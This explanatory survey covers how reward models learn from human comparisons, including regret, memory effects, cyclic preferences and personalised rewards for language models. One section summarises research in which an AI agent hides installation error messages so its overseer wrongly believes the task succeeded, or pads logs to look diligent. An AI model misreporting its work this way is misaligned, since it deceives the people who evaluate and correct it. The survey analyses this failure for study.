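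A consistent preference shows that something is missing but not what it is, so the designer still has to ask her or study the pairs. She may name something measurable, such as the distance to the bystander, or a reason that no list of physical effects would include. If there are several candidates to add, *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) proposes choosing the features that most reduce the teaching risk, which measures how bad a policy can be for the teacher while looking optimal to the learner. In its experiments, this worked consistently better than adding random features, and about as well as choosing features directly by the resulting performance. However, calculating the risk requires the true reward, which a robot that learns from comparisons doesn't have.

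## When a person's ranking depends on more than what happened

If a person dislikes throws that pass close to a bystander, a designer can add the distance from the bystander to φ. But the person's ranking may also depend on things that aren't part of the throw, such as what the arm could have done instead, how she remembers what she saw, which other throws she can choose from, and what she couldn't see.

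### What the robot could have done instead

Methods based on deep networks often ask people to compare segments, which are short pieces of a trajectory. They usually assume that people judge a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards for its steps. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge it by regret, which is how far the segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If chance plays no part,

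regret = V(start) − V(end) − partial return,

where V is the highest total reward still available from a state. The probability of each answer follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in regret in place of the difference in scores.

Suppose a van loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination, which is five steps away.

| Segment | Partial return | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
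|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps toward the destination | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the partial return model predicts that answers will split evenly. The regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the van that is getting closer. The models can also predict opposite choices. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car speeding toward a brick wall that it hasn't yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape has lowered the return so far, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash.

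To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The participants learned to drive a delivery van across a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each step usually cost 1 or 2 depending on the road. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task or been too inattentive, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

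They measured fit by the average negative log probability of people's answers, where lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answers people gave, so regret described people's choices better than partial return but left much unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to favour the segment that improved the van's prospects more.

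With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model did. With about 180 or more, both always led to near-optimal driving. The comparison favored partial return because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help it, and without those pairs the partial return model did worse than random driving.

Some of partial return's weakness is mathematical rather than psychological. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes a reward of −1 per step to +1, so the van then maximizes its reward by never arriving. Comparisons judged by partial return can't reveal this change when the two segments are the same length, because both totals rise by the same amount. The unknown constant in the throwing formula was harmless only because making the throw last longer doesn't add the constant again. This problem doesn't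 affect the figures of 0.62 and 0.57, which Knox and colleagues calculated from the true reward.

### Why no fixed list of outcomes contains regret

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that the partial return model assumes people judge by outcomes. If they judge by regret instead, a ranking can depend on more than φ(τ), because two segments with the same effects can differ in how much better the robot could have done.

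Adding V to the outcomes would help, but V depends on the reward the system is trying to learn. If the person minds brick roads more than the designer thought, the best remaining route changes, and V changes with it. Knox and colleagues therefore recalculate V for every candidate reward. They first calculate how much of each feature various policies would collect starting from each state. For any candidate weights, the system can then score these policies and use the best scores to estimate V.

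This requires a good model of how actions affect the world, but it adds no unknown weights, so it doesn't necessarily need more comparisons and may need fewer. In 100 simulated grids, Knox and colleagues trained each preference model on answers from a simulated teacher that followed that model exactly. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often at every number of answers tested.

Regret and reward often rank complete throws the same way. They do so whenever both throws start from the same situation and nothing is random. But Pinsler and colleagues varied the target from throw to throw and asked about consecutive throws, so the two throws in a pair could have different targets. Suppose the best possible throw scores −0.3 at a near target and −1.0 at a far one, and the arm scores −0.8 at the near target and −1.2 at the far one. The near throw has the higher score, but it falls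 short of the best by 0.5 and the far throw by only 0.2, so someone who allows for difficulty would prefer the far throw. The designer can avoid the problem by asking only about pairs with the same target, but then has fewer pairs to choose from.

The difference is larger when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a gamble wins r points or loses 10 with equal probability, and declining it earns nothing. Someone who ranks the results without error puts winning above declining and declining above losing, whether r is 9 or 11. Her ranking therefore can't show whether r is above 10, which it must be for gambling to be worthwhile. If she ranks the decisions by regret instead, a single comparison shows whether to gamble. When r is 11, she prefers gambling to declining, even if the gamble she saw lost.

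### Training people to answer as the algorithm assumes

A designer can try to make people's answers fit the model instead of changing the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the delivery task. The researchers showed people each segment's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate it, or only changed the wording of the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgement by partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage judgement by regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

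| Intervention | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number shown on the screen | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training in the same task | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training in one task, questions about another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No difference |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

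Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new task tired people out. The untrained group's answers also already matched regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

The learned rewards improved in most of these cases. The exception was training people to use partial return in the same task, which made their answers fit the model better but made the learned rewards worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial return can't supply. They tried the decision-making question again in a version of the task with random events, along with a new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither question significantly moved answers toward the model it was meant to encourage, though the new one unintentionally moved them toward regret.

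Displaying the true numbers isn't possible in practice, because a designer who had them wouldn't need to ask people for rankings. Training people is possible, and it takes time rather than extra comparisons, but it changes their answers and leaves the model's assumption as narrow as before. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people use their reward function to answer, without changing the reward function itself. Their experiments can't show this for people's own values, because the researchers taught every participant which reward to use.

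This kind of training could hide the fact that an outcome-based method leaves out something people care about. If the designer tells someone to judge throws only by miss and speed, her answers will fit those two outcomes well, but she will also stop rejecting throws that pass close to the bystander. A test that uses pairs of throws with equal outcomes will then fail to show that anything is missing. It is safer to train people on a rule that lets them decide what matters, such as "judge the throw, not the luck".

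### What people remember of an episode

Research on memory gives some support to the idea that people judge by a few numbers. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 men to hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose by about one degree. The water was still unpleasant, but 22 of the 32 chose to repeat the longer trial. Of the 21 whose discomfort had clearly fallen at the end, 17 chose it.

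Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the peak-end rule, which is that people judge an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. They also describe an earlier experiment that is closer to judging a robot, because participants rated someone else's experience from a series of discomfort scores. Participants judged 2-5-8 to be worse than 2-5-8-4, although the second series adds discomfort to the first and raises the total from 15 to 19. This fits the peak-end rule, since the average of peak and end is 8 for the first series and 6 for the second. Peak and end together explained 94% of the variance in the ratings, and duration added only 3%.

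This supports using a short φ but counts against the usual way of scoring trajectories, which adds up a reward for every step. Bewley and Lecue explain that this method assumes a person assesses each step separately and then sums accurately. They warn that someone who watches a trajectory unfold may give extra weight to its end and its most intense moments. The person may also react to something that nearly happened, which the recorded events don't include.

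The case for using only the peak and the end is weaker. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and people's overall judgements. The plain average predicted those judgements about as well, and duration had almost no effect. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, the average, the peak and the end each helped predict how people remembered a demanding mental task, while the total did not. The peak and the end may also matter less for mild experiences. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research on ordinary days in which the average over time was the best predictor and endings hardly mattered. Watching a robot arm is probably closer to an ordinary day than to holding a hand in cold water.

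A richer φ can account for this kind of memory, because the peak, the end and the average are all functions of the trajectory. For a robot that scratches a patient's itch, φ could return all three for the force on the skin and for the speed of the arm. That increases the number of outcomes from two to six, and the earlier estimate for a linear reward from 200 comparisons to about 600. If the designer assumes that the person first combines force and speed into one level of discomfort and then takes a weighted average of its peak and end, only three numbers are unknown: the weights on force and speed, and the balance between peak and end.

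*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) applies a related idea to people who interrupt a robot. It assumes the robot's behaviour looks better and better up to some moment, then worse until the person steps in. The algorithm alternates between estimating that moment and fitting a value function to the comparisons it implies.

A more accurate model of people's judgements doesn't always lead to better behaviour. A scratching robot that had learned the peak-end rule perfectly could raise its score by following a painful scratch with half a minute of milder pain. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the longer trial a mistake, and don't believe anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. The designer may therefore want to use the peak-end rule to interpret people's rankings, but have the robot minimise total discomfort.

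### Preferences that go in a circle

A person may judge only by the recorded outcomes and still have preferences that no reward model can describe. For example, suppose she prefers the slower of two throws when their miss distances differ by less than 15 centimetres, and the more accurate one otherwise.

| Throw | Miss | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.1 m | 6 m/s |
| Medium | 0.2 m | 5 m/s |
| Slow | 0.3 m | 4 m/s |

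She prefers slow to medium and medium to fast, because each pair differs by only 10 centimetres. But she prefers fast to slow, because they differ by 20. No scores can reproduce these preferences, because the slow throw would have to score higher than the medium one, the medium one higher than the fast one, and the fast one higher than the slow one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, in general, a reward model can represent a set of preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle.

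Whether individual people have cyclic preferences is disputed. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that they occur consistently and predictably under certain experimental conditions. According to Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, he found them in some people who chose between specially constructed gambles, but his analysis didn't allow each person to have a different true order. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered his data and concluded that unambiguous evidence was lacking. The rule in the throwing example is a lexicographic semiorder, the kind of rule behind Tversky's cycles. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices between gambles fit any model of this type. Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024), in *Violations of transitive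 preference*, were still comparing explanations.

One reason for the dispute is that a changing preference can look like a cycle. If someone cares more about accuracy in one answer and more about speed in the next, each answer may follow a proper order even though the answers together contradict one another. Any proper order agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so a mixture of such orders agrees with at most two thirds of them on average. To rule out this explanation for the three throws, a designer could ask about each pair 20 times, though few would collect 60 answers about three throws. At least 47 of the 60 answers would have to follow the cycle, because a mixture of proper orders would produce that many less than 5% of the time.

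Adding outcomes to φ doesn't help with a true cycle, because a score computed from any list of outcomes still puts the throws in order. The system needs a model that takes both throws as input and predicts the choice directly. With two outcomes per throw, such a model has four inputs instead of two. If Kayal and colleagues' bound for the smoother Matérn reward carried over, learning the model would take about six times as many comparisons. Using it also takes more computation. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that early models of this kind have to evaluate pairs, so the work grows with the square of the number of options. For 100 throws, the model makes 4,950 predictions instead of computing 100 scores.

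Even a perfect model of this person wouldn't identify a best throw, because each of the three loses to another. The evidence for cycles in individuals is weak, so an ordinary reward model is a reasonable starting point for a robot that learns from one person. Cycles are more likely in the pooled answers of many people.

### How other options change an answer

A different problem can arise when people rank three or more throws. Psychologists have described an attraction effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than B, but not clearly worse than A, makes B more popular. The effect doesn't appear in every setting, but the Plackett–Luce formula rules it out. If A and B have equal scores and a new throw scores 1 point less, the formula predicts that people will choose A and B 42% of the time each and the new throw 16% of the time. Under this formula, adding a throw can only lower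 B's share from its original 50%.

If the effect occurs, the ranking of A and B depends on more than φ(A) and φ(B), and measuring more about either throw would not fix this. A model could take the whole set of options as input, but it would have to learn from many different sets. It is simpler to show people only two throws at a time, though sorting three throws this way takes two or three comparisons instead of one ranking.

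Earlier questions can also influence an answer, though comparisons are less affected than ratings. If a series of wild throws makes the next two look better by the same amount, a rating of either would be too high, but the difference between them stays the same and so does the predicted answer. Comparisons don't help if the earlier throws change what the person pays attention to. If five balls in a row have nearly hit someone, she may suddenly care about speed. Asking questions in random order keeps such changes from always favouring the same kind of throw, but a robot that asks about its latest behaviour can't fully randomise the order, because its throws change as it learns.

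### What the person couldn't see

A robot may also record something the person never sees. Suppose the person watches the safe and risky throws from the bystander example through a camera that shows only the target. The risky throw then looks 0.2 points better to her, so she chooses it 55% of the time instead of 6%.

In this case, a richer φ creates false confidence. The robot can record every close pass, but her answers don't depend on them, so the learner will become increasingly certain that close passes don't matter. The test with equal outcomes also fails, because she has no reason to prefer either of two throws that look the same to her.

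*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general form of this problem. In its model, the person forms a belief about what happened from what she saw, and compares the rewards she expects under that belief. An algorithm that assumes she saw everything will train the policy to look good to her. The paper describes two ways this goes wrong, with examples in which an AI agent installs software and the person sees only a log.

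In deceptive inflation, the policy makes the evaluator overestimate its performance more than she would overestimate the best policy's. For example, the agent hides the error messages from a failed installation, and she takes the clean log to mean that the installation succeeded. In overjustification, the policy gives up real reward so that she underestimates its performance less than she would underestimate the best policy's. If a successful installation normally leaves no message and she tends to suspect that the agent skipped it, the agent produces a long log to show that it did the work, even though she would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues prove that if what she sees depends only on what happened, a policy that looks best to her but is not the best must have at least one of these faults.

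Knowing her belief helps, but it may not be enough to recover her values. Suppose she thinks that one in ten throws that hit the target passed close to the bystander. The robot can then learn only the average value of a hit from her answers, with a weight of 0.9 on clear throws and 0.1 on close ones. If that average is −0.3, clear and close hits could be worth 0 and −3, which are her true values. They could also be worth −0.8 and +4.2, in which case the robot should try to hit the target with throws that pass close to the bystander. Both pairs of values predict the same answers, so even unlimited comparisons can't distinguish them.

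Lang and colleagues give an exact condition for this ambiguity. Two ways of scoring trajectories are indistinguishable if their difference, apart from a constant, averages to zero under her belief whatever she sees, and if a sum of rewards over states could produce that difference. The second requirement sometimes removes the ambiguity completely, as in the example with the long log. In that case, small errors in the assumed belief lead to only small errors in the learned reward.

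Lang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated person in four versions of the software task. The standard method never found the best policy, while a method that was given her belief found it in three of the four. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because her answers had left the reward ambiguous. The method was also given the exact probabilities of her answers, which no real system would have.

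The designer would have to find out what a real person believes about everything that person can't see. Lang and colleagues point out that people don't form beliefs about the complete state of a complex environment, and suggest modelling people's expectations about the features that matter for the reward, which applies the outcome idea to beliefs. For the throw, the designer would need only the person's estimate of how often the ball passes close to someone, instead of a belief about all 1,100 numbers in the log. But that estimate may become outdated as the robot learns to throw past the bystander more often than one time in ten.

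Showing her more is usually simpler. A second camera makes each answer slower but doesn't add unknown weights to the reward. The designer could save the two-camera view for the ten-pair test for close passes, and the robot could show one camera's view when it asks about accuracy and speed.

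## When many people rank: shared dimensions in feedback on language models

The earlier sections considered one person teaching one robot. Companies that train language models collect comparisons from thousands of people, who judge written responses to prompts and often disagree. A response takes the place of a trajectory. A programmer can write a two-line outcome map for a throw, but nobody can write one for a response. Several recent methods make a different low-dimensional assumption, that people's rewards differ from one another in only a few ways.

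### Personal rewards built from shared ones

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write person i's reward for response y to prompt x as

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ₁ φ₁(x, y) + … + λᵢⱼ φⱼ(x, y).

The J functions φ are base rewards shared by everyone, and the J numbers λ are the person's own weights. The Bradley–Terry model turns the scores into choice probabilities as before.

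Suppose there are two base rewards, one for detail and one for informality, and response A scores 1 higher than response B on detail but 1.5 lower on informality. For someone who weights detail and informality at (1, 0.2), A's total reward is 0.7 higher than B's, and they choose A 67% of the time. For someone with weights (0.3, 1), A's total is 1.2 lower, and they choose A 23% of the time.

The formula looks like a linear reward on outcomes, but it doesn't assume that each person judges by a few quantities. Each base reward can be a neural network that depends on anything in the text, so if everyone agreed, a single base reward would be enough, even if it depended on a hundred qualities of the writing.

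In one of Shenfeld and colleagues' datasets, each simulated user cares about two of seven qualities, which include length, formality and humour. Two outcomes would be enough to describe any one user's preferences, but a model of all 84 users needs seven base rewards.

The base rewards don't have to match qualities we have names for. If we replaced detail and informality with their sum and their difference, and adjusted everyone's weights to match, every prediction would stay the same. To interpret their base rewards, Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model describe the responses at either end of each main direction. The model produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", which were close to the qualities they had built into the data.

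### Many people teach the base rewards

Shenfeld and colleagues learn the base rewards and the weights together.

1. They arrange the answers in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. A cell contains 1 if the person chose the first response and 0 if she chose the second.
2. Singular value decomposition approximates the table with J numbers for each person and J numbers for each pair.
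3. A neural network learns to produce a pair's J numbers from its text, so that it can also score new responses.
4. Further training adjusts the network and the weights to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

The second step provides a starting point for the fourth, which estimates two sets of unknowns that are multiplied together and so can end at a poor solution. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random numbers instead, the results varied much more from run to run, especially for new users.

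For a new person, the base rewards stay fixed, and estimating her J weights is ordinary logistic regression. The system shows her pairs that differ in the directions where the estimates of her weights are least certain. Fifteen such comparisons worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing reward model to represent each response as 4,096 numbers, and learns a linear map from these to the base rewards. Each person's weights on the base rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1. If some people like long answers and others like short ones, LoRe therefore needs two base rewards, while Shenfeld and colleagues' model needs only one because it can give some people a positive weight and others a negative one.

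Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use the same linear model and analyse how many people it takes to train one. With m raters who give n answers each, their bound on the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error on the whole population is roughly proportional to

√(W/(mn) + B/m),

where W is how much the error varies within one person's answers and B is how much the average error varies between people. More answers from the same raters shrink only the W term, so the gap never closes without more raters. Suppose W is 0.09, B is 0.01 and the budget is 10,000 answers. Asking 1,000 people ten questions each makes the bound less than half as large as asking 100 people 100 questions each.

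### Fifteen answers from a new person

Shenfeld and colleagues trained on two datasets. For the first, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o played the 84 simulated users and judged 100 pairs of responses for each. The second started from PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 people around the world. The method requires participants to judge the same responses, which PRISM's participants had not done, so GPT-4o answered in their place, using their written profiles. This gave about 110,000 answers, or 3% of the full table.

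The researchers used eight base rewards for the first dataset and six for the second. On the second, using more than six brought little improvement when each new user gave 40 answers. This measures the dimension of the preferences GPT-4o imagines from people's profiles, which may be simpler than those people's actual preferences.

The table shows how often an automated judge preferred the personalised response to the language model's original one for new simulated users in the first dataset.

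| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted base rewards | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Variational preference learning | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| Distance from an ideal point | 56% | 59% | 61% |

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning, which uses a network to turn a person's answers into a list of numbers. A reward model then takes those numbers as an extra input. The third method places people and responses in the same space, as Jamieson and Nowak did with items to be ranked. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a separate reward model for each user, which needed more than 500 of that user's comparisons to reach full performance.

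On the PRISM prompts, a language model given participants' own written instructions about what they wanted produced responses that beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. With the base rewards instead, the win rate was 76.7% after five answers and 80.2% after ten.

They then tested the method on 28 volunteers, mostly graduate students in science and engineering, using the base rewards learned from the 84 simulated users. Each volunteer answered 15 comparisons, then chose 15 times between a standard GPT-4o response and a personalised revision of it. Volunteers chose the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

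This is good evidence that people liked the revised responses, but weaker evidence that the personal weights were responsible. The volunteers never saw a revision chosen with somebody else's weights, so some of the gain could come from changes that nearly everyone liked.

Fifteen answers are also too few to estimate eight weights accurately. By the earlier approximation of 4d/m, the typical error in a lead would be about 1.5 without the penalty on large weights. The answers can still show which broad kind of response a person prefers, which may be enough for the system to choose a better one.

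### Real raters, stand-ins and known traits

Bose and colleagues tested their method on real people's answers. The single reward in the table is a linear function of the same 4,096 numbers, fitted to everyone's answers together.

| Data | New people | Answers from each | Single reward | Weighted base rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

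The figures are percentages of new comparisons predicted correctly. On the summaries, the gain was 2.4 points when each of the 20 training raters had supplied 150 answers, and 6.2 points when each had supplied 100. The 10-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for about four answers per person. The model predicted new participants' choices as accurately as those of the people it had trained on. Neither of the two other personalisation methods predicted new participants' choices better than the single reward did, so an independent replication would be valuable.

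Barreto and colleagues wanted to control how much people disagreed, so they simulated the raters. Each rater either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs, which allows 8,192 different raters. The model wasn't given these properties. With 32 learned features and ten answers from each new rater, it predicted about 70% of new choices correctly. Two language models from 2024 that received the same ten answers in their prompts did no better than guessing.

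Barreto and colleagues also took a reward model trained on pooled answers and refitted only its last layer for each new user. This did no better than the original model, which they take as a sign that pooled training doesn't learn the features people disagree about. Another possible reason is that the last layer has far too many weights to fit with ten answers. Bose and colleagues did get useful base rewards from a pooled model's last layer after using many people's answers to reduce it to a few dimensions.

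A more realistic test used eight or ten existing reward models, each trained on human comparisons, in place of individual people. After 50 answers, the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. Barreto and colleagues kept only examples on which at least three of these models disagreed with the majority, so the test shows how much personalisation can help when people disagree but doesn't show how often they disagree.

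A system can also estimate a person's weights from known traits, such as age and education, before she has given any feedback. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) represents the person's traits as a list t and a response's features as a list f. The reward is tᵀΘf, where the matrix Θ has a low rank k. This is the factorised model again, with k base rewards computed from the features and k weights computed from the traits.

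With 20 traits, 4,096 features and a rank of 3, the model has about 12,300 unknowns instead of 81,920. Lee and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best possible policy is at most proportional to the square root of the ratio of unknowns to answers, so the same guarantee takes about a seventh as many answers. They report smaller shortfalls than existing methods in simulations and on a benchmark that uses reward models as raters. But the model assigns the same reward function to any two people with the same recorded traits, even if they would have answered differently.

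### How much a few features explain

These methods assume a number of dimensions and then test whether they predict well. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looks for the dimensions in seven existing datasets of comparisons, after removing questions with an objectively correct answer.

For each dataset, the difference between two responses is represented as a list of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild this list from a small number of features. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature affects people's choices when the responses are equally long.

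Each dataset had 32 features, of which about four were active in a typical pair. Movva and colleagues measured predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The features reached 0.672 on average, and a neural reward model that read the full text reached 0.766. Movva and colleagues calculated that the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal in six datasets.

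The researchers chose the numbers 32 and 4 as settings, so these don't measure how many things people consider. The better evidence for a low dimension is that larger settings hardly improved the predictions. The features also correspond to reasons that people give. In 60% of 5,000 comparisons with a written explanation, a language model found that the explanation matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

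Even so, comparisons can reveal a preference only if the responses differ in the relevant way. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, another of the seven datasets, a single model wrote responses meant to express diverse values, and these differ more in content. A dataset can therefore look low-dimensional because its responses are alike.

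The effect of a feature also depends on the setting. Jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where the public compares language models, but less likely to win in a dataset from Anthropic. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues think this was mostly because the topic was irrelevant to the prompts. A fixed negative weight on the topic would also penalise answers to people who had asked about it.

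Most of this analysis pools everyone's answers, so it shows how many features explain a typical choice, not how many ways people differ. To study those differences, Movva and colleagues used Community Alignment, which records who gave each answer. People disagreed most about whether to use paragraphs or bulleted lists, and the effect of this feature varied almost twice as much between people as that of any other. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

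This supports the idea that a few differences matter most, but adjusting to the largest one helped very little. Learning from 16 conversations how much weight each person gives to paragraphs improved the AUC by at most 1.1%. Movva and colleagues deliberately limited personalisation because they consider formatting safer to personalise than politics. They expect that less restricted methods could improve the AUC more.

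### People outside the shared dimensions

Suppose a blind user listens to responses through a screen reader and dislikes tables, but everyone who trained the base rewards was indifferent to tables. No combination of the base rewards can represent her preference. This is the omission error from the bystander example, except that the designer left out a kind of person instead of a quantity.

Including a few such people may not be enough. A factorisation with a limited number of base rewards favours the differences that explain the most answers. A group that makes up 1% of the raters gives few of those answers, and because each answer is recorded only as a 1 or a 0, the group's strong preferences count no more than weak ones.

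The volunteers in Shenfeld and colleagues' study may include some people of this kind. Participants chose the personalised response 67% of the time on average, but in a breakdown of 25 participants, some chose it almost every time and another group was close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their base rewards covered too few qualities to improve on the standard response for everyone.

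### Pooled comparisons follow a voting rule

Most reward models don't distinguish between raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what such a model learns when its raters disagree. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the raters' answers but isn't an input to the reward model, including the rater's identity.

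Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant makes a response 1 point worse for 80% of users and 10 points better for the other 20%. Mentioning it is then better by 1.2 points on average. But users prefer the response without the grant in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score that response higher.

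Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry fit orders responses by their Borda count, which is how often each response beats another, averaged over all the others. This order can differ from both the majority's choice and the order by average reward. For example, if 60 of 100 raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A, the majority prefers A, but B comes first in the Borda count because it wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%.

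| Response | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although 60% of the raters prefer A to B. If nobody had been asked about C, the model would have scored A highest. The model's order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the company included, even if every rater is consistent and never makes a mistake.

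The rule also lets raters gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 raters who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A comes first.

Pooled comparisons give the same order as the average reward if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent between responses. Without such a condition, no method can always recover that order from anonymous comparisons. For example, if the grant information were worth only 2 points to the low-income students, everyone's answers would stay the same, but leaving it out would be better on average.

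If we record who gave each answer, we can learn a separate reward for each person, so the chatbot could mention the grant only to students who want to hear about it. But this doesn't settle what is best on average. The scale of each person's reward is set by convention, not by their comparisons, so we can't tell from the comparisons whether 10 points for one student are worth more than 1 point each for ten others. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) avoids this problem by treating the preferences of different groups as separate objectives. It looks for policies that can't be made better for one group without becoming worse for another.

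Disagreement can be detected even in anonymous data. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They then calculate the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between responses, and they attribute the rest to hidden context. They tested this on Anthropic's dataset, in which some raters judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness judgments and 0.77 for the harmlessness judgments, but only 0.53 for both together.

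Using the predicted range can also make a system more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of answer preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. A model that scored each response by the low end of its predicted range did so 13% of the time, and it was only slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness (66% versus 68%).

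However, a wide range doesn't show why the answers conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues count a person's random errors as hidden context too, so careless raters and raters with opposite values can look the same. To tell them apart, a company would have to record who answered and ask some of the same people again.
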